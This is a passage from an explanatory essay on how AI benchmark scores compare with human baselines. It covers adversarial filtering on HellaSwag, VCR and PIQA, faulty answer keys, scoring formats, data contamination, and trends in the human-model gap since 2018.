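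When the researchers then replaced the machine-written endings that workers found realistic, BERT's score rose along with people's.

| Part of HellaSwag | People before human checks (%) | BERT before (%) | Gap | People after (%) | BERT after (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video captions | 60 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 94.0 | 51.7 | 42.3 |
| WikiHow | 93.5 | 41.1 | 52.4 | 96.5 | 45.0 | 51.5 |

The two BERT columns aren't fully comparable because half of the final test set covers topics missing from the training set. Still, the human checks seem to have widened the gap by only about eight points on captions and not at all on WikiHow.

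The machine filtering had a much larger effect. BERT scored between 70% and 90% on the WikiHow endings before filtering and about 41% after it. If people would also have scored about 93.5% on the unfiltered endings, filtering widened the gap from somewhere between 4 and 24 points to about 52.

VCR's method, adversarial matching, has no machine-written text in it. Each correct answer also serves as a wrong answer to three other questions. A program picks these by giving every pairing of a question $q_i$ with another question's answer $r_j$ a weight:

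$$W_{i,j} = \log P_{rel}(q_i, r_j) + \lambda \log\big(1 - P_{sim}(r_i, r_j)\big)$$

Here $P_{rel}$ is BERT's estimate of how relevant the borrowed answer is to the question, and $P_{sim}$ is a second model's estimate of the probability that the borrowed answer means the same as the right answer, $r_i$. The program looks for the assignment with the highest total weight, which favors answers that are relevant but not correct.

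λ controls the balance between those two aims. Take a risky borrowed answer with a relevance of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.5, and a safer one with a relevance of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.05. At λ = 0.1 their weights are −0.29 and −0.70, so the risky answer ranks higher. At λ = 1 they are −0.92 and −0.74, so the safer one does. A higher λ makes the questions easier for both people and models.

To choose λ, the researchers had workers answer 100 validation questions at each of several values. *From Recognition to Cognition* reports that they settled on 0.1 for the answers and 0.01 for the rationales because people scored roughly 90% at those values. The published human scores are therefore close to a target the researchers had set in advance. Another λ would have changed both the human and model scores, and probably the gap between them. Using BERT to choose tempting answers may also have put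 R2C at a disadvantage, since R2C reads text through BERT.

### The case for filtering

The best argument for these methods is how well models did without understanding the question. On SWAG, BERT scored 86.7%. When Zellers and colleagues hid the opening of each story and showed BERT only the four endings, it still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%, compared with 25% for random guessing. A person would have little information to answer from in either case. BERT had presumably learned what machine-written endings look like, so its near-human score on SWAG was weak evidence of common sense.

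Wrong answers written by people contain similar clues. On four video question-answering tests with human-written wrong options, a version of BERT that saw only the answers scored between 33.8% and 45.8%, where chance was 20%. On VCR the same model scored 27.6%, just above chance at 25%. VCR uses adversarial matching, in which each answer appears once as the right option and three times as a wrong one, and this removed nearly all of the clues in the answers themselves. BERT still reached 53.8% on VCR when it saw the question and answers without the image.

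According to *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), AFLite's particular advantage is that it can remove clues that nobody knew about beforehand.

However, a filter only removes the clues that its own model can use. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) took questions from a state judicial exam and deleted every one that a model could answer from the options alone, which left 67.8% of them. With the question hidden, the same model scored 20.4% on the remaining items, below chance, while GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, scored 51.5%.

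If the same is true of commonsense tests, a filter based on BERT would make the gap too wide for BERT and its relatives, and too narrow for later models that can use the clues BERT missed. Nobody can tell from a PIQA score alone how much of it comes from the leftover clues.

### Are filtered tests fair to other models?

BERT scored highest of the models tested on HellaSwag, at 47.3%, even though Zellers and colleagues had filtered the questions against it. The filtering made the test hard for every model they tried, including ESIM+ELMo, an older system that fell from 59% on SWAG to 33.3% on HellaSwag. On PIQA, by contrast, BERT scored lowest of the models tested.

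Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four existing tests, including the commonsense tests Cosmos QA and Social IQa. They filtered each test with AFLite 18 times, using a different model each time, then scored fully trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered set.

Stronger filter models made the tests harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, with chance at about 33%. The effect was smaller on the two commonsense tests, where most models stayed far above chance.

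Models also fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same pretrained model, except for the weakest, which had no room to fall. No model rose. Rankings were generally unstable, and Phang and colleagues suggest this may be partly because models end up so close to chance that a few questions decide their order. Their version of AFLite filtered only the evaluation questions, while Bisk and colleagues also filtered PIQA's training questions, so the effect may differ in size on PIQA.

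Li (2026) proves in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that when several models filter a test together, a model's own vote can never raise its score on the remaining questions, provided the researchers score the same answers that it voted with. The panel keeps a question only if fewer than a set number of its models solve it, so a model's vote matters only when the other votes leave the question one correct answer short of removal. The question is then removed if the model solves it and kept if the model fails.

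Li measured the penalty by replacing one voting model at a time with an outsider. With eight models on the panel, voting lowered a model's score by 4.07 points on BigCodeBench, a programming test, and by 6.48 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. With 96 models, the penalty on BigCodeBench was 0.39 points. When Li scored the models on differently worded versions of the programming tasks, the penalty with eight models was 1.24 points, so it doesn't depend entirely on reusing the same answers. Models that hadn't voted lost about 0.7 points when half the panel came from their family.

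PIQA used a single filter model, which is when such a penalty should be largest. Li's figures don't transfer directly, because AFLite uses simple classifiers rather than the model's own final answers. They are still a reason to ignore BERT's gap on PIQA and look at a model outside BERT's family. RoBERTa is closely related to BERT, so even its 15.7-point gap may be slightly too wide.

### Filters also collect bad questions

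A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong, so a filter that keeps the questions a model fails will keep both kinds. In experiments by Phang and colleagues, the original annotators had agreed less on the questions that survived filtering, and less still when the filter model was stronger. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

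*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measures how often the images that classifiers get wrong are mislabelled. It can do this because people have relabelled all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs for testing image classifiers. By one relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share rises to 28% among the images that one common classifier gets wrong, and to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group get wrong. Those 1,892 images include about 21% of all the mislabelled images but under 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

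In VQA v2, a set of questions about images with ten human answers each, disputed answers were also more common among the questions models failed. Guo counted an official answer as disputed if fewer than half of the ten people had given it. About 19% of the official answers were disputed overall, compared with 66% for the questions that six models all failed.

Choosing questions that models get wrong can raise the share of faulty questions, but human checks seem to prevent much of this. ImageNet-A consists of images that a classifier got wrong, from which people selected the clear ones. One annotator who relabelled a sample found about 10% of the labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet. On PIQA, the main checks came before AFLite, so the filtering could have raised the share of faulty questions again. But when Bisk and colleagues tested people on the remaining questions, the majority vote matched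 the key on 94.9%. So at most 5.1% of the questions can have a wrong answer in the key that most voters noticed.

### What a 4% error rate does to scores

Suppose a two-option test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 40 of them. A person who answers every question correctly scores 96.0%, and no amount of care will raise that. In general, if someone's true accuracy is *a* and their mistakes have nothing to do with the faulty answers, their expected score is

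$$0.96a + 0.04(1 - a) = 0.04 + 0.92a$$

because a wrong answer earns a point whenever the key is wrong too. Someone who is right 98% of the time scores 94.2%. Someone who is right 80% of the time scores 77.6%. The gap between them shrinks from 18 points to about 16.6, so random errors in the key make gaps slightly smaller, not larger.

Now suppose a model answers the 960 good questions correctly and gives the key's wrong answer on 20 of the 40 faulty ones. It scores 98.0%, two points above the perfect person, despite answering 20 questions incorrectly.

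A model can pick up such habits by fine-tuning on thousands of questions that the same people wrote and labelled. If the writers of a test tend to mark the more convenient of two workable solutions as correct, as in PIQA's question about clocks, the model will learn from the training questions to prefer convenience. People who see only a few examples don't get the chance to learn that preference.

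There is some direct evidence that models earn credit for wrong answers. Guo rescored the best of 103 models on part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of images chosen because a strong classifier had failed on them. Under the corrected labels, the model gained credit on 26% of its original errors, but it lost credit on 13% of its original successes because the object it had named wasn't in the picture. Its score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. A score above a human baseline of about 95% could likewise reflect better judgement or better imitation of the answer key, and finding out which requires examining the questions on which the model and the people disagree.

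### Commonsense questions with more than one good answer

Many commonsense questions have no single right answer, only more and less plausible ones. Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, tested how often the option marked correct is also the most plausible. They took 125 questions each from CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, which asks about people's feelings and motives in everyday situations. Five people rated each option's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and nobody rated more than one option for the same question.

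On 22.4% of the questions in each test, the option with the highest average rating wasn't the official answer. In one Social IQa question, Ash redeems themselves by retaking a failed test, and the task is to say how Ash will feel. The raters gave "proud" 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" isn't the official answer.

The 22.4% probably overstates the share of questions with a doubtful key. With only five ratings per option, chance sometimes decides which option ranks first, and the raters agreed only modestly, with an alpha of 0.46 on Social IQa and 0.64 on CommonsenseQA. When Palta and colleagues showed other people the whole question and asked for the best option, the majority matched the key more than 87% of the time. This suggests the share is closer to one in eight than one in four, and some of those will be questions that people simply got wrong. But noise doesn't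 explain all the mismatches. The researchers read through them and found that most were ambiguous or had options that didn't fit the question, while most of the other questions had no obvious problem.

They also compared people with GPT-4, in a version from January 2024, on both groups of questions.

| Questions | People (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa, key differs from top-rated option | 71.2 | 53.8 | 17.4 |
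| Social IQa, other questions | 94.4 | 89.9 | 4.5 |
| CommonsenseQA, key differs from top-rated option | 70.4 | 59.3 | 11.1 |
| CommonsenseQA, other questions | 92.6 | 92.0 | 0.6 |

GPT-4 was 7.4 points behind people on Social IQa and 3.1 points behind on CommonsenseQA. The doubtful questions make up less than a quarter of each sample but account for about half of the gap on Social IQa and about five-sixths on CommonsenseQA. These shares are rough because each doubtful group has fewer than 30 questions. They still suggest that by early 2024 much of the remaining gap on CommonsenseQA had little to do with common sense.

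A published key doesn't show this kind of disagreement, because it gives one answer per question and no record of how many people chose it. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word "noise" for differences between judgements that ought to be the same, and a noise audit measures it by collecting several people's judgements on every case. In an audit of ComVE, 244 crowdworkers marked 2,000 short statements, such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple", as plausible or implausible, with five labels per statement. All five workers agreed on 1,249 statements, one dissented on 497, and they split three to two on the remaining 254. Most of the noise came from disagreement about particular statements, such as whether a dog plays volleyball, and hardly any came from some people accepting more statements than others did.

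ChatGPT then judged 100 statements from each group. Its answers scored differently when graded against the workers' majority answers than against the benchmark's published key.

| Workers' labels | Share of statements (%) | ChatGPT against the majority (%) | ChatGPT against the published key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 62 | 95 | 95 |
| Four against one | 25 | 90 | 86 |
| Three against two | 13 | 70 | 76 |

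Changing the answer key moved the score by six points on the most contested statements. Over the whole benchmark the differences nearly cancel out, and both keys give ChatGPT between 90% and 91% when each group is weighted by its size. Changing the key on contested questions can easily produce a difference of a few points between two systems, but it is unlikely to eliminate the gap between models and people on a test like this one.

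The audit also covered TG-CSR, a test about situations such as camping trips. Six people labelled every question, and each typically agreed with the majority of the other five on more than 85% of them. So an individual may score well below 100% even when the answer key is the majority view of other careful people.

### When experts re-grade a test

The largest known effect of faulty answer keys and grading comes from benchmarks of academic physics problems, which don't test everyday knowledge of objects. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), faculty members and graduate researchers checked six of these benchmarks, whose problems range from undergraduate exercises to questions near the research frontier. The table shows the scores of GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, before and after the corrections.

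| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5 | 90.2 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0 | 94.6 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0 | 92.1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3 | 78.7 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0 | 87.2 |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3 | 87.5 |

The experts examined 308 apparent errors. They traced 194 to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to the grading, and only 19 to the model. In one PHYBench problem, about the tension in a rope around three balls, the model answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ and the answer key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$. These are equal, but the automatic grader gave no credit.

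The scores before and after the corrections come from different sets of questions, which matters most for HLE-Physics. There, experts reviewed only the questions that the model failed on every attempt, and removed the 86 that turned out to be faulty. Removing 86 questions that earned no credit would raise a score of 47.3% to 82.3%, so the removals can account for the whole increase. The removed questions were faulty, but a faulty question whose listed answer the model happened to match would have stayed in. This works like adversarial filtering in reverse and probably makes the corrected score somewhat too high.

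CMT-Benchmark, a test of the theory of solids and liquids, gives clearer evidence. Experts reviewed all 50 questions, whether or not the model had failed them, repaired 29 and dropped one. Ansari and colleagues used the same grader before and after. The rise in the model's score from 61.0% to 87.2% is therefore mostly due to better questions and answer keys.

Faults on this scale can survive in research-level physics because few people can check the answers. Ordinary people can check the answer key of an everyday test, and a high human score shows that they mostly agree with it. Unless the voters on PIQA shared the key's mistakes, correcting that key could raise a model's score by about five points at most.

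## Can scores from different papers be compared?

Scores are comparable only if the papers tested their models in the same way, and often they didn't. In *Do Language Models Learn Commonsense Knowledge?*, Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) ran one language model with 7 billion parameters on PIQA's validation questions under several reasonable setups. Its score ranged from 62.5% to 78.7%, so its gap to the human score of 94.9% ranged from 16 to 32 points. On HellaSwag, the same model's score ranged from 50.8% to 70.5%.

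### Trained on the test's questions, or not

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, shows how much training on a benchmark's own questions can affect scores. With 32 worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, while the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. On WiC, the test about word meanings on which people scored 80%, the fine-tuned system got 76.1% and GPT-3 got 49.4%, which is no better than guessing. A comparison with people in 2020 could therefore have reported a gap of about 4 points or about 31, depending on which result it used.

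Models can get similar scores on a benchmark after very different amounts of training on it. RoBERTa scored 79.2% on PIQA in 2019 after training on more than 16,000 of its questions. The model Li and colleagues tested scored 78.7% without training on any. Adding ten examples to the prompt raised its score to only 79.1% on PIQA, but from 48.5% to 52.7% on Social IQa. People usually get instructions and perhaps a few practice questions, so a few-shot score is normally the most comparable to a human score.

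### Naming an option, or scoring its text

One common format lists lettered options in the prompt, and the model has to name one. Another, often called the cloze format, includes only the question in the prompt, and researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to the text of each option as a continuation. People see all the options together, so the first format is closer to their task.

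*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models in both formats without giving any examples. On PIQA, the models averaged 60.3% when they had to name the letter of an option and 78.0% when their answer was taken from the probabilities they gave to each option's text. On HellaSwag, the averages were 34.4% and 70.8%. On CommonsenseQA, the letter format scored higher, with 69.4% against 39.7% for text. CommonsenseQA options are mostly short phrases that are hard to judge without comparing them, whereas a HellaSwag option continues a passage, which is what language models learn to do in training.

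Which format works better also depends on how strong the model is. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) scored 15 models in both formats, with five examples in the prompt.

| Model | PIQA, letter (%) | PIQA, text (%) | HellaSwag, letter (%) | HellaSwag, text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 52.2 | 68.9 | 23.6 | 48.0 |
| Llama2-7B | 63.2 | 77.5 | 41.4 | 78.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 77.3 | 81.6 | 63.8 | 81.8 |
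| Llama3-70B | 91.6 | 83.1 | 89.1 | 89.5 |

The smallest model is close to chance with letters because it hasn't learned to use them, so its letter score is a poor measure of what it knows. The largest does much better with letters on PIQA, where it trails people by about 3 points in one format and 12 in the other.

Current chat models usually write out an answer, which a program then reads. *Global PIQA* recommends this method for most purposes and allows up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves room for some reasoning before the answer. It reserves scoring by text probabilities for models that haven't been trained to follow instructions.

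### Correcting for length

Text probabilities bring another choice, because every extra word makes an answer less probable. Suppose a model gives each word of a five-word answer a probability of 0.2, and each word of a ten-word answer 0.3. The short answer has a total probability of 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 and the long one 0.3¹⁰ = 0.000006. The short answer wins, although the model finds each word of the long one more likely. Researchers therefore often divide the logarithm of the probability by the answer's length:

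$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{\ln P(a \mid q)}{\text{length}(a)}$$

Here *q* is the question, *a* is the answer, and the length is in tokens or characters.

In the study by Gu and colleagues, 15 models averaged 57.5% on HellaSwag without a correction for answer length, 73.0% with a per-token correction and 74.5% with a per-character one. The correction raised Llama3-70B from 70.3% to 89.5%, which cut its gap to human accuracy from about 25 points to 6. On PIQA it added less than a point on average, probably because the two solutions often differ by only a word or two.

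A different correction divides the answer's probability by the probability the model gives that answer without the question. This removes the credit an answer gets for sounding plausible on its own, and it cut the PIQA average from 76.8% to 64.1%.

### How much can a model score without the question?

Li and colleagues hid the question and had the model choose the most probable answer. Their 7-billion-parameter model chose the right PIQA solution 71.6% of the time without the goal and 78.7% with it. On HellaSwag, where chance is 25%, it scored 51.9% without the context and 70.6% with it. On WinoGrande, it scored at chance without the context. A model with only 44 million parameters scored 62.7% on PIQA without the goal, so adversarial filtering had left some clues in the answers.

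Using some of those clues may take real physical knowledge. For example, blowing into a tin can and tying it with a rubber band is strange whatever the goal. People could probably also score above 50% without seeing the goals, but Bisk and colleagues report no such score. The model had closed 64% of the gap to human accuracy if we measure from 50%, but only 30% if we measure from 71.6%, which is too harsh if people can also use the clues.

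### Wording, samples and picking the best

Small changes to a prompt shift scores only slightly. Gu and colleagues changed the punctuation and labels, swapped three of the prompt's five examples, and then did both. Llama3-8B scored 81.6% on PIQA with the original prompt and 80.7%, 82.4% and 82.8% with the three variants. Changing the answer options can matter more. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that paraphrasing only the correct option raised scores by 5 to 9 points on tests that included HellaSwag, so a fair test has to paraphrase every option.

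Scores are also harder to compare when models answer different questions. PIQA's test answers are hidden, so researchers now mostly report validation scores, which are suitable for comparison with human scores but hard to compare with older test scores.

Some papers test models on only a sample of a benchmark's questions. Gu and colleagues used 1,000 of the 1,838 PIQA validation questions and 1,000 of the 10,042 for HellaSwag. If a model answers about 82% of questions correctly, its score on such a sample would typically be within 0.8 points of its full score on PIQA and 1.2 points on HellaSwag. A one-point difference between a sampled score and a full one is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

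Picking the best result also raises a score. The four Llama3-8B results above average 81.9%, but the best is 82.8%. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of a small language model, did much of this well by using the full question sets and rerunning the rival models with the same software instead of copying their scores. But it chose its final model from six candidates by their average on the same six tests it reported, and it acknowledges that this biases the average upwards.

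Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to choose the better format for each question, which raised the PIQA score of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, from 76.7% to 88.4%. But they list the position of the answer among the classifier's inputs. If that means the correct answer, the classifier could learn which format would get each question right. Choosing formats that way is a generous way to score a two-option test, since someone who guesses twice at random and keeps the better guess scores 75% on average.

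### The same model in different papers

Gu and colleagues also collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions unrelated to the ARC puzzles. The last column has their own scores under a fixed protocol.

| Model | Lowest published (%) | Highest published (%) | OLMES protocol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 42.4 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| Llama2-13B | 48.8 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
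| Mistral-7B | 54.9 | 60.0 | 78.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 60.2 | 78.6 | 79.3 |

The differences can change which model looks better. On one public leaderboard, Llama2-13B scored 59.4% and Llama3-8B scored 60.2%. In Meta's Llama 3 documentation, they were 11 points apart. Both sources used 25 examples, but the leaderboard scored the text of each option, while Meta asked for a letter.

The OLMES protocol fixes the prompt, the five examples, the length correction and the questions. It tests each model in two formats, one where the model picks a lettered option and one where each option is scored separately, and reports the higher score. This favours the models slightly, but it avoids marking down small models that can't match letters to answers, or large models that would do better if they could compare the options. OLMES covers ten tests, including PIQA, HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande.

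### Questions that were already in the training data

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for searching very large text collections, found several ways this happens. Some benchmarks take their questions from the web, other sites and benchmarks reuse those questions, and papers and blogs quote them as examples.

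PIQA is exposed to contamination because its validation questions and answers are public, and because Bisk and colleagues prompted its writers with pages from instructables.com. HellaSwag is more exposed, because a model may have read the real endings of its WikiHow questions word for word on the public website, which doesn't contain the machine-written wrong endings. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found 12.4% of HellaSwag's test questions on the web. *Gaperon* (2025) found that models with high HellaSwag scores also tend to have a large gap between their scores on the WikiHow questions and on the video captions. For people, that gap was 2.5 points.

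Researchers usually look for contamination by searching the training text for sequences of words from the test. They can then compare the model's score on all the questions with its score on the "clean" ones, which overlap too little with the training text to count as contaminated. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, call the difference between the two scores the estimated performance gain.

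The results depend heavily on what counts as a match between a benchmark question and the training data. The GPT-3 researchers flagged 29% of PIQA, and the model scored 3 points lower on the questions they had not flagged. Meta's reports *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reached opposite conclusions about PIQA. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) and *FLUX* (2026) searched open training datasets for longer or nearly exact matches.

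| Check | What counted as a match | PIQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | Sequences of at least 10 to 50 tokens | No detectable gain | Detectable gain |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Enough of the question in 8-token sequences | 55% flagged, gain of about 8 points | 85% flagged, gain of 14 to 15 points |
| *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* | 13 words in a row | 6 questions | 80 questions |
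| *FLUX* | Exact or nearly exact text | 8 questions | 82 questions |

The training collections also differ, but these results suggest that whole PIQA questions rarely appear in open training data, while short phrases from them are common. For the first Llama models, Singh and colleagues found that the most informative threshold for flagging a PIQA question was 13% of its tokens. At that threshold, a single eight-token phrase can flag any question of up to about 60 tokens, which is probably most of them.

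I would therefore not attribute Llama 3's 8-point gain to memorising PIQA. Meta chose the threshold that gave the largest significant gain, which pushes the estimate up. The gain was also similar for the models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (8.5, 7.9 and 8.1 points), although the largest repeated passages of its training text about four times as often as the smallest. More likely, questions full of common how-to phrases are easier. If so, people would also do better on them, and the gap between people and the model on the clean questions would be smaller than the drop in the model's score suggests. However, Singh and colleagues found that larger models in the first Llama family generally gained more from overlap, so memorisation may still play some part.

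The scoring format may add to the effect. Singh and colleagues suggest that when researchers score the text of each option, any fragment of the right answer in the training data, even one from an unrelated page, can make that answer more probable. Outsiders can't run any of these checks on a model whose training data is private.

### Copying an old human score

Researchers can rerun an old model under their own setup, but they rarely retest people. They usually copy the human score from the original paper, even if it was measured under different conditions. A "Human: 94.9" row in a new PIQA table is the accuracy of a majority vote by screened workers in 2019, even if every model in the table answered each question only once.

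*In Case You Missed It* (2024) shows that the same human score can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on how models are tested. People score 92% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Llama 3.1 70B scored 48% when it judged each option separately and 89% when it saw all the options together. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 96% with all the options together, above the human score. Showing models all the options is probably the fair comparison, since people normally see them all when they take a multiple-choice test.

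### A checklist for tables with a "human" row

1. Did the researchers test people themselves, or copy the score? If they copied it, look up the original study.
2. Is the human score an average of individuals or a majority vote, and how many people and questions does it cover?
3. Did people and models answer the same questions, from the same validation or test set?
4. Did the models see all the options together, as people did? If researchers scored the text of each option, did they correct for length?
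5. Did the models train on the benchmark's questions, or see examples in the prompt?
6. Is each model score from one run, or the best of several?
7. How well does the model do without seeing the question?
8. Could the questions have been in the training data, and has anyone checked?
9. Is the gap larger than the margin of error of the smaller sample, which is usually the human one?

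## How have the gaps changed since 2018?

The gap has closed on two of the four benchmarks. A system matched the human score on VCR in July 2024, and a model had passed the human score on PIQA by November 2026. On WIQA and ProPara, the best comparable results date from 2021 and 2022, when people were still well ahead. The table gives the first and latest gaps. A negative gap means the system scored higher than people.

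| Benchmark | First gap (points) | Latest comparable gap (points) | Chance-adjusted score, first and latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 15.7 (2019) | −1.1 (2026) | 65%, 102% |
| VCR, answer | 25.9 (2018) | −0.4 (2024) | 61%, 101% |
| VCR, answer and rationale | 41.0 (2018) | 0.0 (2024) | 48%, 100% |
| WIQA | 22.5 (2019) | 13.8 (2021) | 64%, 78% |
| ProPara | 34.3 (2018) | 20.5 (2022) | No chance level |

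The first models on PIQA, WIQA and VCR's answer step trailed people by different amounts, but all had covered between 61% and 65% of the distance from chance to human accuracy. By the end of 2021, the best fine-tuned systems had covered 89% of that distance on PIQA and 90% on VCR's answer step, compared with 78% on WIQA.

WIQA's questions aren't necessarily harder than PIQA's. The best PIQA system of 2021 had 11 billion parameters, while the best WIQA system used a version of RoBERTa with about 355 million. DeBERTa-Large, which is similar in size to that version of RoBERTa, later scored 87.4% on PIQA, which is 83% of the distance from chance to human accuracy. Model size therefore probably explains about half of the difference between the two benchmarks.

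### PIQA

The human score in every row below is the 94.9% that a majority vote of screened workers reached on the validation questions.

| Year | Model | Setting | Questions | Score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RoBERTa | Fine-tuned | Validation | 79.2 | 15.7 |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | Fine-tuned | Test | 77.1 | 17.8 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Few-shot | Test | 82.8 | 12.1 |
| 2021 | UNICORN | Fine-tuned | Not stated | 90.1 | 4.8 |
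| 2021 | Gopher | Zero-shot | Not stated | 81.8 | 13.1 |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | Zero-shot | Not stated | 81.8 | 13.1 |
| 2022 | UL20B | Not stated | Test | 90.7 | 4.2 |
| 2024 | Phi-3.5-MoE | Five-shot | Not stated | 88.6 | 6.3 |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Zero-shot | Not stated | 84.7 | 10.2 |
| 2025 | Mistral Small 24B Base | Not stated | Not stated | 91.3 | 3.6 |
| 2026 | Hy4 flash Base | Apparently four-shot | Not stated | 84.4 | 10.5 |
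| 2026 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Five-shot | Not stated | 96.0 | −1.1 |

Most rows from Gopher onwards come from LLM Reference, a site that collects scores from developers' own papers and model descriptions. UNICORN's score comes from HyperAI's list of published results, *Question Answering On Piqa*, and UL20B's comes from a similar tracker, Wizwand's *Physical Commonsense Reasoning on PIQA (test)*.

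Fine-tuning closed most of the gap on PIQA early. In 2021, UNICORN, which was trained on several commonsense tests together, came within five points of the human score. It may already have been about as good as one typical worker. Voting added about five points to the human score on SWAG and about four on CommonsenseQA 2.0. If it added as much on PIQA, the average worker would have scored around 90% or 91%, close to UNICORN's 90.1% and UL20B's 90.7%. This estimate is rough because Bisk and colleagues don't report how many people voted on each question.

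Models that hadn't trained on PIQA seem to have improved much less. Gopher scored 81.8% in 2021. DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.7% in 2024, and the other three models in DeepSeek's table scored between 82.6% and 85.9%. Tencent's Hy4 flash Base scored 84.4% in 2026.

The scoring format probably explains much of this plateau. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Llama3-70B scored more than eight points higher on PIQA when it chose a letter than when it was scored by comparing the probabilities it gave to each answer's text. Baidu labels ERNIE's 96.0% "EM", for exact match, which suggests that the model wrote out an answer and a program checked it against the key. Gopher and its successors may therefore have learned more about the physical world than their scores suggest. For the same reason, the 11.6-point gap between Hy4 and ERNIE is a poor measure of how much the two models differ.

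ERNIE's lead over people is only about 20 questions, if Baidu used the 1,838 validation questions. The human score is uncertain by about a point, so the result is closer to a tie with the panel of workers than a clear win. Three other models in Baidu's comparison scored 93.6%, 95.0% and 95.2%. If the average worker scored around 90%, ERNIE and all three of these models are clearly ahead of a typical person. Contamination may account for part of the models' scores.

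Small models have also caught up with the fine-tuned models of 2019. Apple's OpenELM-3B scored 78.2% zero-shot on PIQA, one point below the validation score of RoBERTa fine-tuned on 16,000 questions. A version with 270 million parameters scored 69.8%, about the same as the fine-tuned GPT of 2019.

PIQA is still in use, mainly for small models and for base models, which developers haven't yet trained to follow instructions. Wizwand's list for the test set includes at least 15 results from April and May 2026, all between 75% and 85%. Trackers disagree about the record, though. Wizwand's *physical reasoning* page, which covers several tests, has three entries for PIQA, with best scores of 81.3%, 91.3% and 82.2%. Anyone who picks the wrong entry could conclude that people are still 13 points ahead.

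### VCR

VCR's history is the easiest to follow because nearly all of it comes from one leaderboard that has always used the same hidden test answers. Teams email their predictions to Rowan Zellers, one of the benchmark's creators, and the scores are listed on the Visual Commonsense Reasoning site. A system has to choose its answer before it sees the rationales, because they contain hints about the right answer. To enforce this, teams submit a choice of rationale for each of the four possible answers.

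| Date | System | Answer (%) | Rationale (%) | Both (%) | Gap on both (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2018 | R2C | 65.1 | 67.3 | 44.0 | 41.0 |
| Sept 2019 | UNITER-large, 10 models | 79.8 | 83.4 | 66.8 | 18.2 |
| Nov 2020 | BLENDER | 81.6 | 86.4 | 70.8 | 14.2 |
| Nov 2022 | HunYuan_vcr | 85.8 | 88.0 | 75.6 | 9.4 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, four-shot | 73.5 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 28.8 |
| Sept 2023 | GPT4RoI | 89.4 | 91.0 | 81.6 | 3.4 |
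| July 2024 | OV-Grounding | 91.4 | 92.8 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| 2018 | People | 91.0 | 93.0 | 85.0 | |

These are all test scores. The leaderboard doesn't list how each team trained its system, but all the systems except GPT-4 were presumably fine-tuned on VCR's training questions.

More than half of the original gap closed in the first ten months, as researchers adapted BERT-style models to images. It narrowed by only about nine more points over the next three years. Then GPT4RoI, which combines a large language model with a way of reading selected parts of an image, narrowed it by another six.

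Some of the early gains on VCR came from combining models, which has much the same effect as a majority vote among people. One UNITER-large model scored 62.8% on both steps, and ten combined scored 66.8%. ERNIE-ViL-large went from 66.3% with one model to 70.5% with 15. VCR's human scores also come from votes, so the combined systems are arguably fairer to compare with them.

With four examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 19 points below the best system of the time and only slightly above ViLBERT, a July 2019 model that scored 54.8%. In early 2023, the gap to people was therefore about 9 points for the best system, which had trained on VCR, and about 29 for GPT-4, which had not.

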